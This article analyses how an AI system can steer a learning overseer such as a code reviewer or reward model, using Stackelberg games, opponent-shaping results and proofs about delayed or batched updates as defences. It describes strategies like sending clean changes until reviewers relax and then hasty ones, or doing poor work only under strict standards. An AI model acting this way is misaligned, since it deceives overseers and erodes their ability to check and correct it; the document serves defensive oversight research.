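# Resisting influence from the system one trains: learning speed, fixed update rules and shaping-aware learning

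## How a trained system can steer the overseer that learns from it

In AI training, an overseer is a person or program that evaluates what a system does and scores, corrects or trains it accordingly. Many overseers also learn. A human reviewer forms a view of which work needs close reading, and developers retrain a reward model (a program that predicts how people would rate an answer) on fresh outputs of the system it scores. This keeps the overseer's judgement up to date, but it also means that the system's behaviour affects the standard the overseer will apply later, as well as the system's current score. A system that would score better under a different standard can therefore gain by behaving in ways that shift the overseer towards that standard.

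For example, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) from AI coding agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. They approved 27.9 percent of the agents' work in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the last tenth. Their requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and their comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

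Approval may have risen because the agents wrote better code. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and do not rule this out. The strongest evidence against it is that approval rose with each reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better agents would have raised approval among new and experienced reviewers alike. The number of comments also fell, which Yu and colleagues interpret as reviewers growing less careful, but this is weaker evidence because better code also draws fewer comments. The rise in approval was clearly different from zero for only one of the four agents compared, GitHub Copilot. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a similar trend among users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Newcomers let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20 percent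 of sessions, and users grant it more autonomy as they gain experience.

If a developer trained a coding agent on the number of approvals it collects, the agent could collect more approvals for the same effort by sending small, clean changes until the reviewer stops reading closely, and hasty ones after that, than by keeping its quality constant. Yu and colleagues did not look for such behaviour, and their data show only that the opportunity for it may exist.

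Some overseers have written rules for relaxing their checks. MIL-STD-105D, a standard that the US Department of Defense published in 1963 for sampling manufactured goods, lets inspectors draw much smaller samples after ten lots in a row have passed, if those lots had few enough defects, production is continuous and the responsible authority agrees. As a safeguard, a lot with too many defects brings normal inspection back. Brown and Rutemiller (1974), in *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes*, calculated that under one of the plans, inspectors check on average about 33 items per lot from a supplier with 0.25 percent defective items, and 80 from a supplier with 2 percent. But the calculation assumes that each supplier has a constant defect rate, so it doesn't cover the case relevant here, a supplier who saves the bad lots for the period of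 small samples.

### Adaptation, by-product and shaping

A trained system can gain at its overseer's expense without steering the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks). An agent trained under such developers will learn to write reassuring plans and code that passes tests, whether or not the code works. The agent is simply adapting to a fixed overseer. The weakness existed before the agent arrived and the agent's behavior doesn't change it, so the developers can deal with it by writing better tests.

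Steering begins when the system's behaviour changes the overseer's standard in a way that raises the system's score. Optimisation can produce this without anyone designing it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) give the example of a program that recommends news and is scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict.

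Krueger and colleagues built a very small test to find out when a learner takes the unintended route. A program predicts two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best immediate answer is zero for both. If it instead predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, it does worse on that number now, but the other number varies less at the next step and future errors shrink. An ordinary learning algorithm, which corrects each error as it comes, gave the intended answer. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With this outer loop, the learners often took the unintended route, even though nobody had changed the measure of error. The outer loop compared results over a period long enough to include the benefits of having changed the world, and it kept the learners that had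 produced those benefits.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) gives an informal definition that fits this result: an incentive for a behaviour exists if the behaviour raises the reward that the system receives during training. By this definition, a system has an incentive to steer an overseer that learns if reward earned after the overseer has changed its standard counts towards the score of the behaviour that changed it. This holds even if the system has no representation of the overseer. Krueger and colleagues tried to stop later reward from reinforcing such behaviour by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from the changes it had made. This worked in the small tests but not in their simulation of a recommender.

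Deliberate shaping differs from by-product steering in what the designer asks the system to maximise. A shaper chooses actions for their effect on what another learner learns, as well as for their immediate payoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes this as nudging the other players' learning towards outcomes that the shaper prefers. In experiments, the other player is usually a naive learner, which improves its own payoff and treats the shaper as fixed. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained shapers to maximise their total payoff over as many as 100 successive updates by the other player. "Deliberate" refers to that objective, which amounts to looking ahead through the other player's updates, and does not imply an inner intention. The two forms of steering can look identical to the overseer, but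 they call for different remedies. A developer may remove a by-product by changing what counts towards the score, while an overseer facing a system built to shape has to rely on its own way of learning.

### Who leads and who follows

In game theory, a player's best response is the choice that gives that player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, each a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. When one player's choice is already in place and the other best-responds to it, the first player is the leader and the second is the follower. The leader's Stackelberg value, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, is the highest payoff the leader can get by committing to one fixed strategy, possibly a randomised one, to which the follower best-responds.

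A small game illustrates these terms. The trained system picks a number x between 0 and 1, and the overseer picks a number y between 0 and 1. The system receives x(1 − x − y) and the overseer receives y(1 − x − y). Picking a larger number gives a player a larger multiple of 1 − x − y, but it also shrinks that factor, which both payoffs share. Economists use the same formulas for two firms that each decide how much to produce. Here x and y don't represent any particular behaviour, and nobody has measured these payoffs on a real overseer, but the game is simple enough to solve by hand.

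For a given x, the overseer's payoff is highest at y = (1 − x)/2. By symmetry, the system's best response to a given y is x = (1 − y)/2. Both conditions hold together only at x = y = 1/3, the Nash equilibrium, where each player gets 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

If the system leads, it can choose x on the basis that the overseer will settle on y = (1 − x)/2. The system's payoff is then x(1 − x)/2, which is highest at x = 1/2. The overseer responds with y = 1/4, so the system gets 1/8 and the overseer gets 1/16. Randomising x would not help the system, because the overseer would respond to the average of x and the system's payoff would fall by the variance of x. The system's Stackelberg value is therefore 1/8. If the overseer leads instead, the two swap choices and payoffs.

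| Who leads | x (system) | y (overseer) | System gets | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Nash equilibrium) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| The system | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| The overseer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/8 |

When the system leads, the overseer loses about 44 percent of its equilibrium payoff, while the system gains 12.5 percent. In absolute terms, the overseer's loss is three and a half times the system's gain.

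To move from the equilibrium to the lead, the system has to accept a temporary loss. Suppose both players stand at 1/3 and the system moves to 1/2. Until the overseer reacts, the system gets 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12, which is less than the 1/9 it had. A naive learner would go back to 1/3. A shaper accepts the loss of 1/36, waits for the overseer to learn its new best response, and from then on gets 1/72 more per round than at the equilibrium. If the overseer takes one round to adjust, the system recovers its loss two rounds later. The overseer becomes the follower by responding correctly to what it sees.

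### When steering does harm

If the two players' interests coincide completely, steering does the overseer no harm, because whatever raises the system's payoff also raises the overseer's. Shaping can even help both players escape a pattern of play that is bad for them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) had language models play the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but can each take a hare alone. Two naive learners mostly hunted hares and averaged 1.30 points a round. When a shaper replaced one of them, both players averaged 3.96.

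Leading also brings no advantage when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, provided that both players can randomise and the follower plays well. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses by a fair coin toss breaks even on average against any opponent, including a shaper.

Naive learners nevertheless lose to shapers at matching pennies. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, the shaper averaged +0.20 and the naive learner −0.20, whereas play at the Nash equilibrium gives both players zero. Garcia Segura and colleagues used language models as both players and found +0.99 and −0.99, almost the largest gap the game allows. Opposed interests alone cannot explain these losses, because the learner could have averaged zero by tossing a coin. The naive learner repeatedly misjudges its own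 payoff because it works out what would have been the best response to the opponent it has just met, and the shaper has changed its play by the time the learner acts on the answer.

Shaping is a danger to an overseer in two situations. The first is when its interests partly overlap with the system's, as in the game with x and y, where even an overseer that judges everything correctly ends up worse off as a follower. Most oversight is presumably like this, since the developer and the system both do well when the work is good but disagree about how much checking it should get. The second is when the overseer misjudges, which can harm it under any degree of conflict. For example, a reviewer who takes passing tests as proof of correct code will count many quick approvals as a success while defects accumulate unnoticed.

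### Three defences and a common yardstick

An overseer can update much faster than the system, which leaves the system less time to exploit an outdated standard but also makes the overseer follow the system more quickly. If it instead updates much more slowly, it may become the leader, but it risks applying an outdated standard for longer.

The overseer can also commit to a fixed update rule, announced or at least settled in advance, for reacting to whatever it sees. Commitment makes the overseer the leader, but the content of the rule matters as much as its being fixed. Always best-responding to the last round is also a fixed rule, yet it makes the system the leader. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes the ideal as an uninfluenceable learning process, whose result depends only on facts about the environment that the system cannot control.

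The remaining defence is a shaping-aware update, which takes into account that the system also learns and may be steering the overseer. Before relaxing its oversight, the overseer tries to predict what the system will do afterwards.

A defence should be judged by comparing what the overseer gets with what it would have got from a system that works, and improves against the standard in force, but does not act in order to change that standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which deals with AI systems that change what people want, uses a different baseline. It measures a system's influence against the way a person's wants would have developed if the system had done nothing. That baseline is less useful for an overseer, because a coding agent that does nothing leaves the reviewer with nothing to review. In the game with x and y, a system that does not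 steer gives the overseer the Nash payoff of 1/9. A defence that leaves the overseer with 1/16 has therefore failed, and one that yields 1/8 has made the overseer the leader.

Harm to the overseer should be judged by its actual payoff, including any defects, rather than by its own impression of how things are going. A change in the overseer's standard does not prove harm. A reviewer who relaxes because the code really has improved has learned something true and saves time, and the naive hunter gained from being shaped.

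The evidence on these defences is of four kinds. A theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, so its relevance to oversight depends on whether those assumptions hold, such as whether the overseer knows its own payoffs or how much the system's objective counts later rounds. Simulations between learning algorithms can establish that shaping works and how much a learner may lose, but the size of the loss depends on the game. Garcia Segura and colleagues, for instance, used a single small language model and games with two actions per player. Experiments with trained verifiers (programs that check another system's answers) and reward models test a realistic overseer, but a result from one training set-up may not carry over to another. Studies of people and markets are the only direct evidence on how human judges behave when somebody profits from misleading them. As with the code reviews,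 though, it is hard to tell from the outside whether a judge has been steered or has learned.

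## What is proved about learning faster or slower than the other player

Theorems about learning faster or slower than another player rely on timescale separation, a large gap between the rates at which the two players update. The best-known result is that the slower player can end up as the leader. The most important condition for this result concerns what the slower player's updates respond to, which has little to do with speed.

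### Two learners on different clocks

In the game with x and y, the system receives x(1 − x − y) and the overseer receives y(1 − x − y). Suppose the overseer updates many times for each update by the system. While x is fixed, the overseer's best response is fixed at (1 − x)/2, and each overseer update brings y closer to it. If each update halves the remaining gap, ten updates leave less than a thousandth of the original gap. By the time the system updates again, y is practically equal to (1 − x)/2.

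The system therefore earns almost all of its payoff after the overseer has settled. For a given x this payoff is x(1 − x)/2, whatever y was when the system chose x. The overseer's reaction curve gives the y at which the overseer settles for each x, here (1 − x)/2. A fast enough overseer is always on this curve, so the system only has to find the point on it with the highest payoff.

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) makes the argument exact for players who follow noisy gradients. A player's gradient is the direction in which a small change to its own choice raises its payoff fastest. Both players take smaller and smaller steps, but the slow player's steps shrink faster, so the ratio of slow to fast steps goes to zero. The slow player therefore hardly moves while the fast player converges as if its opponent were fixed. Over the much longer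 time the slow player takes to move noticeably, the fast player stays close to its reaction curve.

The proof requires that, for each choice of the slow player, the fast player's learning settles at the same point wherever it starts, and that this point doesn't jump when the slow player's choice changes a little. A reviewer who might settle on either of two standards, depending on earlier experience, doesn't meet the first requirement.

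In oversight, it isn't always obvious which player is the slow one. It depends on how long each side's behaviour or standard stays in place compared with the time the other side needs to adapt to it. If a developer freezes a model and gives it to reviewers who keep learning, the model is the slow player, even though it no longer learns at all. The overseer is the slow player when a developer trains a system to convergence against a fixed reward model and only then retrains the reward model.

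### The slower player as leader

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, studied decision-makers who judge people by a rule, such as a bank that uses credit scores, and agents who adjust their behaviour to be judged favourably. The decision-maker corresponds to the overseer and the agents to the trained system. Earlier work had assumed that the agents respond instantly to every new rule, which makes the decision-maker the leader. Zrnic and colleagues let each side learn at its own pace. They call a decision-maker proactive if it updates less often than the agents, and reactive if it updates more often. An epoch is the period from one update of the slower player to the next.

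By the main theorem, the slower player leads. If the decision-maker is proactive (slower than the agents), play approaches the rule that has the lowest loss once the agents have adapted to it. If the decision-maker is reactive (faster than the agents), play approaches the behaviour that is best for the agents once the decision-maker has adapted to it.

One example is a spammer who changes tactics once a week while the spam filter retrains every few hours. The spammer's clicks over the week depend almost entirely on the retrained filter, so the spammer benefits from choosing emails according to how they will change the filter. Another example comes from a study of ride-sharing drivers who logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on. This worked because the algorithm adapted far faster than the drivers did.

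#### A slow decision-maker

The proactive half of the theorem assumes that the agents are no-regret learners within each epoch, meaning that their average payoff approaches that of the best single behaviour against the current rule as the epoch gets longer. It also assumes that the decision-maker's loss, measured after the agents have adapted, is a convex function of the rule, so a search cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

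The decision-maker then learns by trial and error. Let φ be its current rule, with d adjustable parameters. It draws a random direction u of length 1, deploys the slightly altered rule φ + δu for one epoch, and records the loss L that results from the agents' average behaviour. Its next rule is

φ_next = φ − η (d/δ) L u

where δ is the size of the trial and η is the step size. (If this step leads outside the set of permitted rules, the decision-maker takes the nearest permitted one.) A trial that ends in a high loss pushes the rule away from u more strongly than a trial that ends in a low loss, so over many epochs the rule drifts towards lower losses. The decision-maker needs no knowledge of the agents' payoffs, because the loss it records already includes their reaction.

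This way of leading is slow. Over T epochs, the bound on the decision-maker's total excess loss grows in proportion to √d · T^(3/4), so the bound on the average excess loss per epoch shrinks only as T^(−1/4). Halving that average bound takes sixteen times as many epochs. If an epoch is a complete training run of an AI system, few developers could carry out more than a handful.

Zrnic and colleagues proved that a constant number of agent updates per epoch is enough if the agents use gradient descent on a sufficiently curved loss and start each epoch where they ended the last. For example, if the loss's largest curvature is ten times its smallest and the agents take half the largest step that the theorem allows, the formula requires 45 updates per epoch. If the agents started afresh in each epoch, the extra loss would keep accumulating at a constant rate.

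The no-regret assumption excludes much of what an overseer has to worry about, because an agent that does its best against the current rule in every epoch never gives up payoff in one epoch to influence the decision-maker's next update. But the trial-and-error rule is easy to influence in this way. A system that looked ahead could behave well whenever the overseer tried a more lenient standard and badly whenever it tried a stricter one, and the overseer would drift towards leniency. The theorem does not cover this behaviour, and separate proofs address how far delay helps against a patient system.

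The decision-maker must also observe its true loss. An overseer that can't see some defects would move towards the standard with the lowest visible loss, and a slow update gives the system plenty of time to learn which defects the overseer misses.

#### A fast decision-maker

The reactive half requires the decision-maker to reach its best response before the agents move again. The agents' no-regret condition also differs here, because their average payoff must approach what the best single behaviour would have earned under the rule the decision-maker would have adopted in response to it. An agent that only improves against the rule in force does not meet this condition. The theorem holds in the limit as epochs become longer and more numerous. It gives no rate of convergence, so an overseer can't use it to work out how long a system would take to gain the lead.

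### When being led is an advantage

In the game with x and y, the follower loses 44 percent of its equilibrium payoff. But Zrnic and colleagues found that in some common prediction problems, the decision-maker and the agents both do better when the agents lead and the decision-maker follows.

Their simplest case is linear regression. The decision-maker predicts each agent's outcome from measured features, and its loss is half the squared error. The agents can shift their features by a distance of up to B to raise the prediction, but the shift doesn't change the true outcome. Suppose there is no noise and the vector of true coefficients has length 1. At the solutions, everything happens along the direction of this vector, so two numbers are enough to describe the game: the weight t that the decision-maker gives to the features and the distance m by which the agents shift them. The decision-maker's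 loss is

½[(1 − t)² + m²t²]

and the agents gain mt. The first term is the cost of giving honest information too little weight, and the second is the cost of letting the manipulation through. For a given m, the best weight is t = 1/(1 + m²), so the decision-maker relies less on the features the more the agents manipulate them.

Now let B = 2. If the decision-maker leads, the agents use their whole budget whenever the weight is positive, so m = 2. The best weight is then 1/5. The decision-maker loses ½(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.40 and the agents gain 2 × 1/5 = 0.4.

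If the agents lead, they choose m knowing that the decision-maker will then set the weight t to 1/(1 + m²). Their gain is m/(1 + m²), which is 0.4 at m = 2 but 0.5 at m = 1, so they choose m = 1 and use only half of their budget. The decision-maker responds with t = 1/2 and loses ½(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25.

| Who leads | Shift m | Weight t | Decision-maker loses | Agents gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 1/5 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
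| Agents | 1 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The Nash equilibrium of this game is the same as the outcome when the decision-maker leads, because the agents' best response to any positive weight is to use the full budget. Agents that only improved their responses to the current rule would therefore leave the decision-maker with a loss of 0.40. The decision-maker's loss is lower than this when the agents steer it.

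For budgets of 1 or less, the order of play makes no difference. The example also depends on the prediction having no constant term. All agents shift their features by the same amount, so a decision-maker who could subtract a constant from every prediction would cancel the manipulation, whoever led. But Zrnic and colleagues proved that both sides also do at least as well with the agents leading in logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no predictions). There, only the agents who deserve a "no" manipulate their features, so a constant would not undo the damage so easily.

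The two games have different outcomes because the follower's reaction rewards opposite behaviour. When x rises, the overseer lowers y, which raises the system's payoff, so a leading system pushes x up and leaves the overseer worse off. When manipulation rises in the regression, the decision-maker lowers the weight, which reduces the agents' payoff, so leading agents manipulate less. Real overseers differ in the same way. Fast learning is a better defence for a reviewer who trusts test results less after finding code that does nothing except pass the tests, because that reaction gives a leading system a reason to stop producing such code. It is a weaker defence for a reviewer who reads less closely as more requests come in, because that gives the system a reason to send more.

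Zrnic and colleagues also simulated logistic regression, with 100 data points and 50,000 epochs in each run. In one set of runs, the agents had a fixed budget for changing their features and made 200 fast updates per epoch. With a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better when the agents led, provided that the chance of a data point being a genuine "yes" was 10 or 50 percent. When that chance was 90 percent, or the budget was 1, the two orders of play converged to the same losses. Another set, with 100 fast updates per epoch, replaced the budget with a rising penalty for changing features. Both sides again did better with the agents leading when the penalty was small, and the difference disappeared when the penalty was large and the chance of a genuine "yes" was 90 percent.

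These runs contained 10 million and 5 million fast updates, so they show the long-run behaviour that the theorem predicts but provide little evidence about shorter interactions. In every run, the slower player used the trial-and-error update, which measures the other player's reaction. The simulations therefore don't separate the effect of being slow from the effect of taking that reaction into account.

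### Speed alone does not move the resting point

We can separate the two effects in the game with x and y. Suppose each player follows only its own gradient, treating the other's choice as constant. The system's gradient is 1 − 2x − y and the overseer's is 1 − x − 2y. A learning rate scales a gradient without changing where it is zero. Whatever the ratio of their learning rates, the players therefore come to rest only at x = y = 1/3, and they converge to that point if their steps are small enough.

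This remains true when the overseer is so fast that it is always on its reaction curve. With y = (1 − x)/2, the system's gradient becomes 1/2 − 3x/2, which is zero at x = 1/3. The system could earn more further along the curve, but its gradient doesn't reflect this because it measures the effect of changing x with y held fixed.

To reach x = 1/2, the system has to include the overseer's reaction in its update. Fiez and colleagues give the slow player an update that does this. Let U be the leader's payoff, V the follower's payoff and r(x) the follower's reaction curve. The leader follows the total derivative

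dU/dx = ∂U/∂x + (∂U/∂y) · r′(x)

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies the effect of the follower's choice on the leader's payoff by the amount that the follower's choice will change. The slope of the reaction curve comes from the follower's payoff:

r′(x) = −(∂²V/∂y²)⁻¹ · ∂²V/∂y∂x

In the game with x and y, ∂²V/∂y² is −2 and ∂²V/∂y∂x is −1, so the slope is −1/2. The effect of y on the system's payoff is −x. The total derivative is therefore 1 − 2x − y + x/2, or 1 − 3x/2 − y. At the Nash equilibrium, where the ordinary gradient is zero, the total derivative is 1/6, so the system keeps raising x until it reaches x = 1/2, with the overseer at y = 1/4.

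Solving for the resting points under each combination of updates gives the following results.

| System follows | Overseer follows | x, y | System gets | Overseer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own gradient | Own gradient | 1/3, 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Total derivative | Own gradient | 1/2, 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Own gradient | Total derivative | 1/4, 1/2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Total derivative | Total derivative | 2/5, 2/5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

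Every row holds for any ratio of learning rates, as long as the steps are small. A system that has the correct slope can lead in this game even if it learns faster than the overseer. Learning slowly doesn't let a system lead if it ignores the reaction. If both players try to lead, each gets less than at the Nash equilibrium, though the overseer still gets more than it would as a follower.

Fiez and colleagues simulated a larger version of the same game, in which two firms with different costs decide how much to produce. When both followed their own gradients at equal rates, they settled at quantities of 30.67 and 33.67. When one firm, the leader, followed the total derivative on a slower schedule, it produced 46 and the follower produced 26. The game's formulas imply that this raises the leader's profit by 12.5 percent and lowers the follower's by about 40 percent. The simulation changed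 the update and the speed together, but the algebra shows that the new resting point comes from the update.

More generally, if the follower always has a single best response, a leader's payoff at a Stackelberg equilibrium is at least as high as at any Nash equilibrium. But Fiez and colleagues warn that, outside games of pure conflict, a leader learning by the total-derivative update may cycle or settle at a point that isn't a Stackelberg equilibrium.

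#### Learning to lead by trial and error

The total-derivative update requires the leader to know the curvature of the follower's payoff, which a trained system would rarely have in explicit form. But the theorems of Zrnic and colleagues show that a player can do without this knowledge by learning slowly enough for the other player to adjust. In the game with x and y, moving from 1/3 towards 1/2 lowers the system's payoff at first and raises it only once the overseer has adjusted. The system will therefore continue towards 1/2 if it waits for the overseer to settle before comparing payoffs, but go back to 1/3 if it compares them immediately.

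*Follower Agnostic Learning in Stackelberg Games* (Maheshwari, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) proves that a leader can learn by letting its followers adapt before each of its updates, in a broad class of games with one leader and several followers. The leader tries its current choice and a slightly altered one, lets the followers adapt for K steps in each case, and compares its own payoffs. It needs to see what the followers do, but doesn't need to know their objectives or how they learn. The theorem assumes that the followers' responses converge to a single equilibrium. The leader's remaining error shrinks as K grows. If each step halves the followers' distance from equilibrium, the paper's formula gives a K of about 20 for a leader with 100 parameters and 10,000 rounds. The theorem guarantees a point where the leader's gradient along the reaction curve is close to zero, which may be only a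 local optimum.

Krueger and colleagues' small test fits this account, because their learners often took the unintended route once population-based training compared results over a longer period. In both cases, the outcome depends on when the comparison takes place.

A developer therefore can't judge from the ratio of learning rates alone whether the system could learn to lead the overseer. If the system's reward for an action ends before the overseer has reacted, a fast overseer doesn't make the system the leader. If the reward, or the selection of one version of the system over another, covers a period in which the overseer adapts, training can find the leader's behaviour without any model of the overseer. A faster overseer then makes the system's task easier, because more of the overseer's reaction falls within that period.

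Zrnic and colleagues point out that if agents can choose their own speed and both want to lead, each has a reason to update more slowly than the other, and in the extreme case they might never interact. In training, the developer usually sets how often both the system and the overseer update, so this problem need not arise. The system can still keep its behaviour constant for long periods, however, if its reward favours doing so.

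### When interests are directly opposed

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, following is never worse than leading. Let L be the amount that the decision-maker loses and the agents gain, let θ be the decision-maker's choice and let μ be the agents' choice. If the agents lead, they maximise the loss that remains after the decision-maker has responded. If the decision-maker leads, it minimises the loss that remains after the agents have responded. The two results always satisfy

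max over μ of min over θ of L(μ, θ) ≤ min over θ of max over μ of L(μ, θ)

This is because a follower can adapt to the leader's choice, whereas the leader needs one choice that holds up against every response. For any pair of choices μ* and θ*, the lowest loss against μ* is at most L(μ*, θ*), and L(μ*, θ*) is at most the highest loss that θ* allows. For the best μ* and the best θ*, this lowest loss and this highest loss are equal exactly when the game has a Nash equilibrium. Matching pennies without randomisation has no Nash equilibrium, and the player who shows a coin second can win every time.

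This is the best case for a fast overseer, but the overseer must finish responding before the system moves again. The naive learners that lost to shapers at matching pennies always responded one step too late.

Zero-sum games also differ in that ordinary gradients can be enough to reach the leader's solution. At the follower's best response, a small change in the follower's choice has no effect on its own payoff. In a zero-sum game, the change has no effect on the leader's payoff either, so the second term of the total derivative is zero and the leader's ordinary gradient is correct. In the game with x and y, this term isn't zero, because a small change in y still changes the system's payoff when the overseer is at its best response.

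The ratio of learning rates still matters in zero-sum games because it determines which resting points are stable, meaning that learners return to them after a small disturbance. Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, proved that, under some smoothness conditions, a resting point remains stable at every ratio above some finite threshold if and only if it is a strict local Stackelberg equilibrium with the slow player leading. Any other stable resting point becomes unstable once the ratio is high enough.

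A simplified version of one of their examples shows the mechanism. The slow player picks x to make the quantity −x² − 2xy − y²/2 small, and the fast player picks y to make it large. The only resting point is x = y = 0. If y stayed at 0, the slow player could reduce the quantity by moving x away from 0. But the fast player's best response is y = −2x, which makes the quantity x², so the slow player does best at x = 0. The players settle at the resting point if the fast player's learning rate is more than twice the slow player's, and move away from it if the ratio is lower.

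In another example by Fiez and Ratliff, two players with equal learning rates settle at a point where the maximising player could gain by moving either way along one of its dimensions. When that player learns more than twice as fast as its opponent, the point becomes unstable. An overseer in direct conflict with a system can therefore avoid settling on choices that aren't even locally good for it by learning faster. The threshold of 2 is specific to these examples. In general it depends on how both players' payoffs curve, so an overseer that can't write down the payoffs can't calculate it in advance. The theorem also covers only players who start near the resting point.

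### Speed and the choice between equilibria

When a game has several stable equilibria, the players' relative learning speeds can determine which one they reach. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003), in *The Red King effect*, found that when two species divide the benefits of a mutualism, a relationship from which both gain, the slower-evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share. The Red Queen theory, by contrast, holds that species evolving alongside each other benefit from evolving quickly. Suppose both species start out demanding the larger share, and each would do better by accepting the smaller share than by continuing the conflict. The faster species adapts sooner and accepts less, after which the slower one has no pressure to change. A book chapter of the same year, also titled *The Red King Effect*, describes slow evolution as effectively tying a species' hands, which lets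 it commit to threats. If both species instead start out accepting little, the faster one is the first to take more. Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, found in their own model that rewards, unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners can shift the advantage between the slower and faster species. A slow overseer might benefit in the same way if thorough and light checking were both stable outcomes, but only if checking was thorough to begin with and the system gave way before the overseer did.

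## What is proved about delaying updates against a patient system

A system that cares about later rounds may accept a loss now so that the overseer learns the wrong lesson. The theorem about slow decision-makers does not cover this possibility. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, describe the problem for a seller who offers a good to the same buyer in every round and uses the buyer's answers to learn what price to ask. Suppose the good is worth 0.80 to the buyer. A buyer who thinks only about the current round accepts any price below 0.80, so the seller's price ends up close to 0.80. A buyer who looks ahead can refuse every price above 0.10. The seller then learns that higher prices bring in nothing and settles near 0.10, and the buyer gains about 0.70 in each later round.

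Even a no-regret seller can lose in this way, because 0.10 was the best price in hindsight given the buyer's refusals. Amin and colleagues add that the lower the seller's regret, the faster the deception works. A trained system can mislead an overseer in the same way by doing poor work only under strict standards.

How much a system will sacrifice depends on its discount factor g, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff's value once for each round of waiting. With g = 0.9, a payoff ten rounds away counts for 35 percent of its size, and with g = 0.99 it counts for 90 percent. The sum of these weights over all rounds is 1/(1 − g), which is the system's horizon. A patient system has a g close to 1 and therefore a long horizon.

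### The delay bound

Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, studied a learner that moves first in each round, as an overseer does when it sets a standard and the system responds. Their remedy is for the learner to ignore each observation for D rounds. If payoffs per round lie between 0 and 1, a system with discount factor g will then always choose an action whose immediate payoff is within

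g^D / (1 − g)

of its best response.

Suppose the system gives up more than g^D/(1 − g) in some round by not taking its best response. The proof compares this plan with one in which the system takes its best response in that round and then carries on as before. The overseer behaves identically under both plans until D rounds later, and everything the system can earn from then on is worth at most g^D + g^(D+1) + … = g^D/(1 − g). The system would therefore lose more than it could later gain, so a system that maximises its discounted payoff won't make the sacrifice.

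The table gives the delay the formula requires for a tolerance of 0.01. It also gives the shortest delay at which the bound falls below 1, because a bound of 1 or more does not restrict the system's actions.

| Discount factor g | Horizon in rounds | Delay for a bound below 1 | Delay for a tolerance of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 6,905 | 11,508 |

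A stricter tolerance adds little to the delay. At g = 0.99, going from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only 229 rounds. Greater patience adds much more, since the delay grows slightly faster than the horizon. If each round is one code review, the delay at g = 0.999 is about as long as the whole record of reviews that Yu and colleagues studied.

For any fixed delay, the bound grows without limit as g approaches 1. If an overseer waits 917 rounds because it believes g is 0.99, but g is really 0.999, the bound is about 400. At g = 1, the system values all later rounds equally, and the argument works only if the delay lasts almost to the end of the interaction.

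The bound covers the worst possible game, and a particular game may need less delay. Take the game with x and y, and let the overseer best-respond to what the system did D rounds ago, so that y = (1 − x_{t−D})/2. The system's discounted payoff is highest when, in every round t,

1/2 − 2x_t + x_{t−D}/2 + g^D · x_{t+D}/2 = 0

The last term is the benefit of influencing the overseer D rounds later. When x is constant, the equation gives x = 1/(3 − g^D). A very patient system therefore settles near the leader's choice of 1/2, and a long delay moves it back towards the Nash equilibrium at 1/3. With g = 0.9, the overseer gets 0.069 per round at D = 1, 0.097 at D = 10 and 0.107 at D = 22. With g = 0.99, the overseer gets only 0.068 at D = 10.

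Delay alone can restore this overseer's payoff to the Nash level of 1/9 but can't raise it to the leader's 1/8. To become the leader, the overseer must also search for the standard that works best once the system has responded, as the learning algorithms of Haghtalab and colleagues do.

The overseer must also be able to ignore what it has seen. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine a third party that holds the observations back. A company can hold back the data for a reward model, but a human reviewer who grows more trusting with each clean pull request is updating without delay, regardless of the official schedule.

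### Batching and the cost of waiting

Many developers already update in batches, for example by retraining a reward model once a month. A batched learner keeps its behaviour fixed for B rounds and then uses everything it has observed so far. But what the system does in the last round of a batch affects the overseer only one round later. Haghtalab and colleagues prevent this by running two copies of the learner in alternate batches, so that January's data affect the standard used in March but not the one used in February. This at most doubles the learner's worst-case regret.

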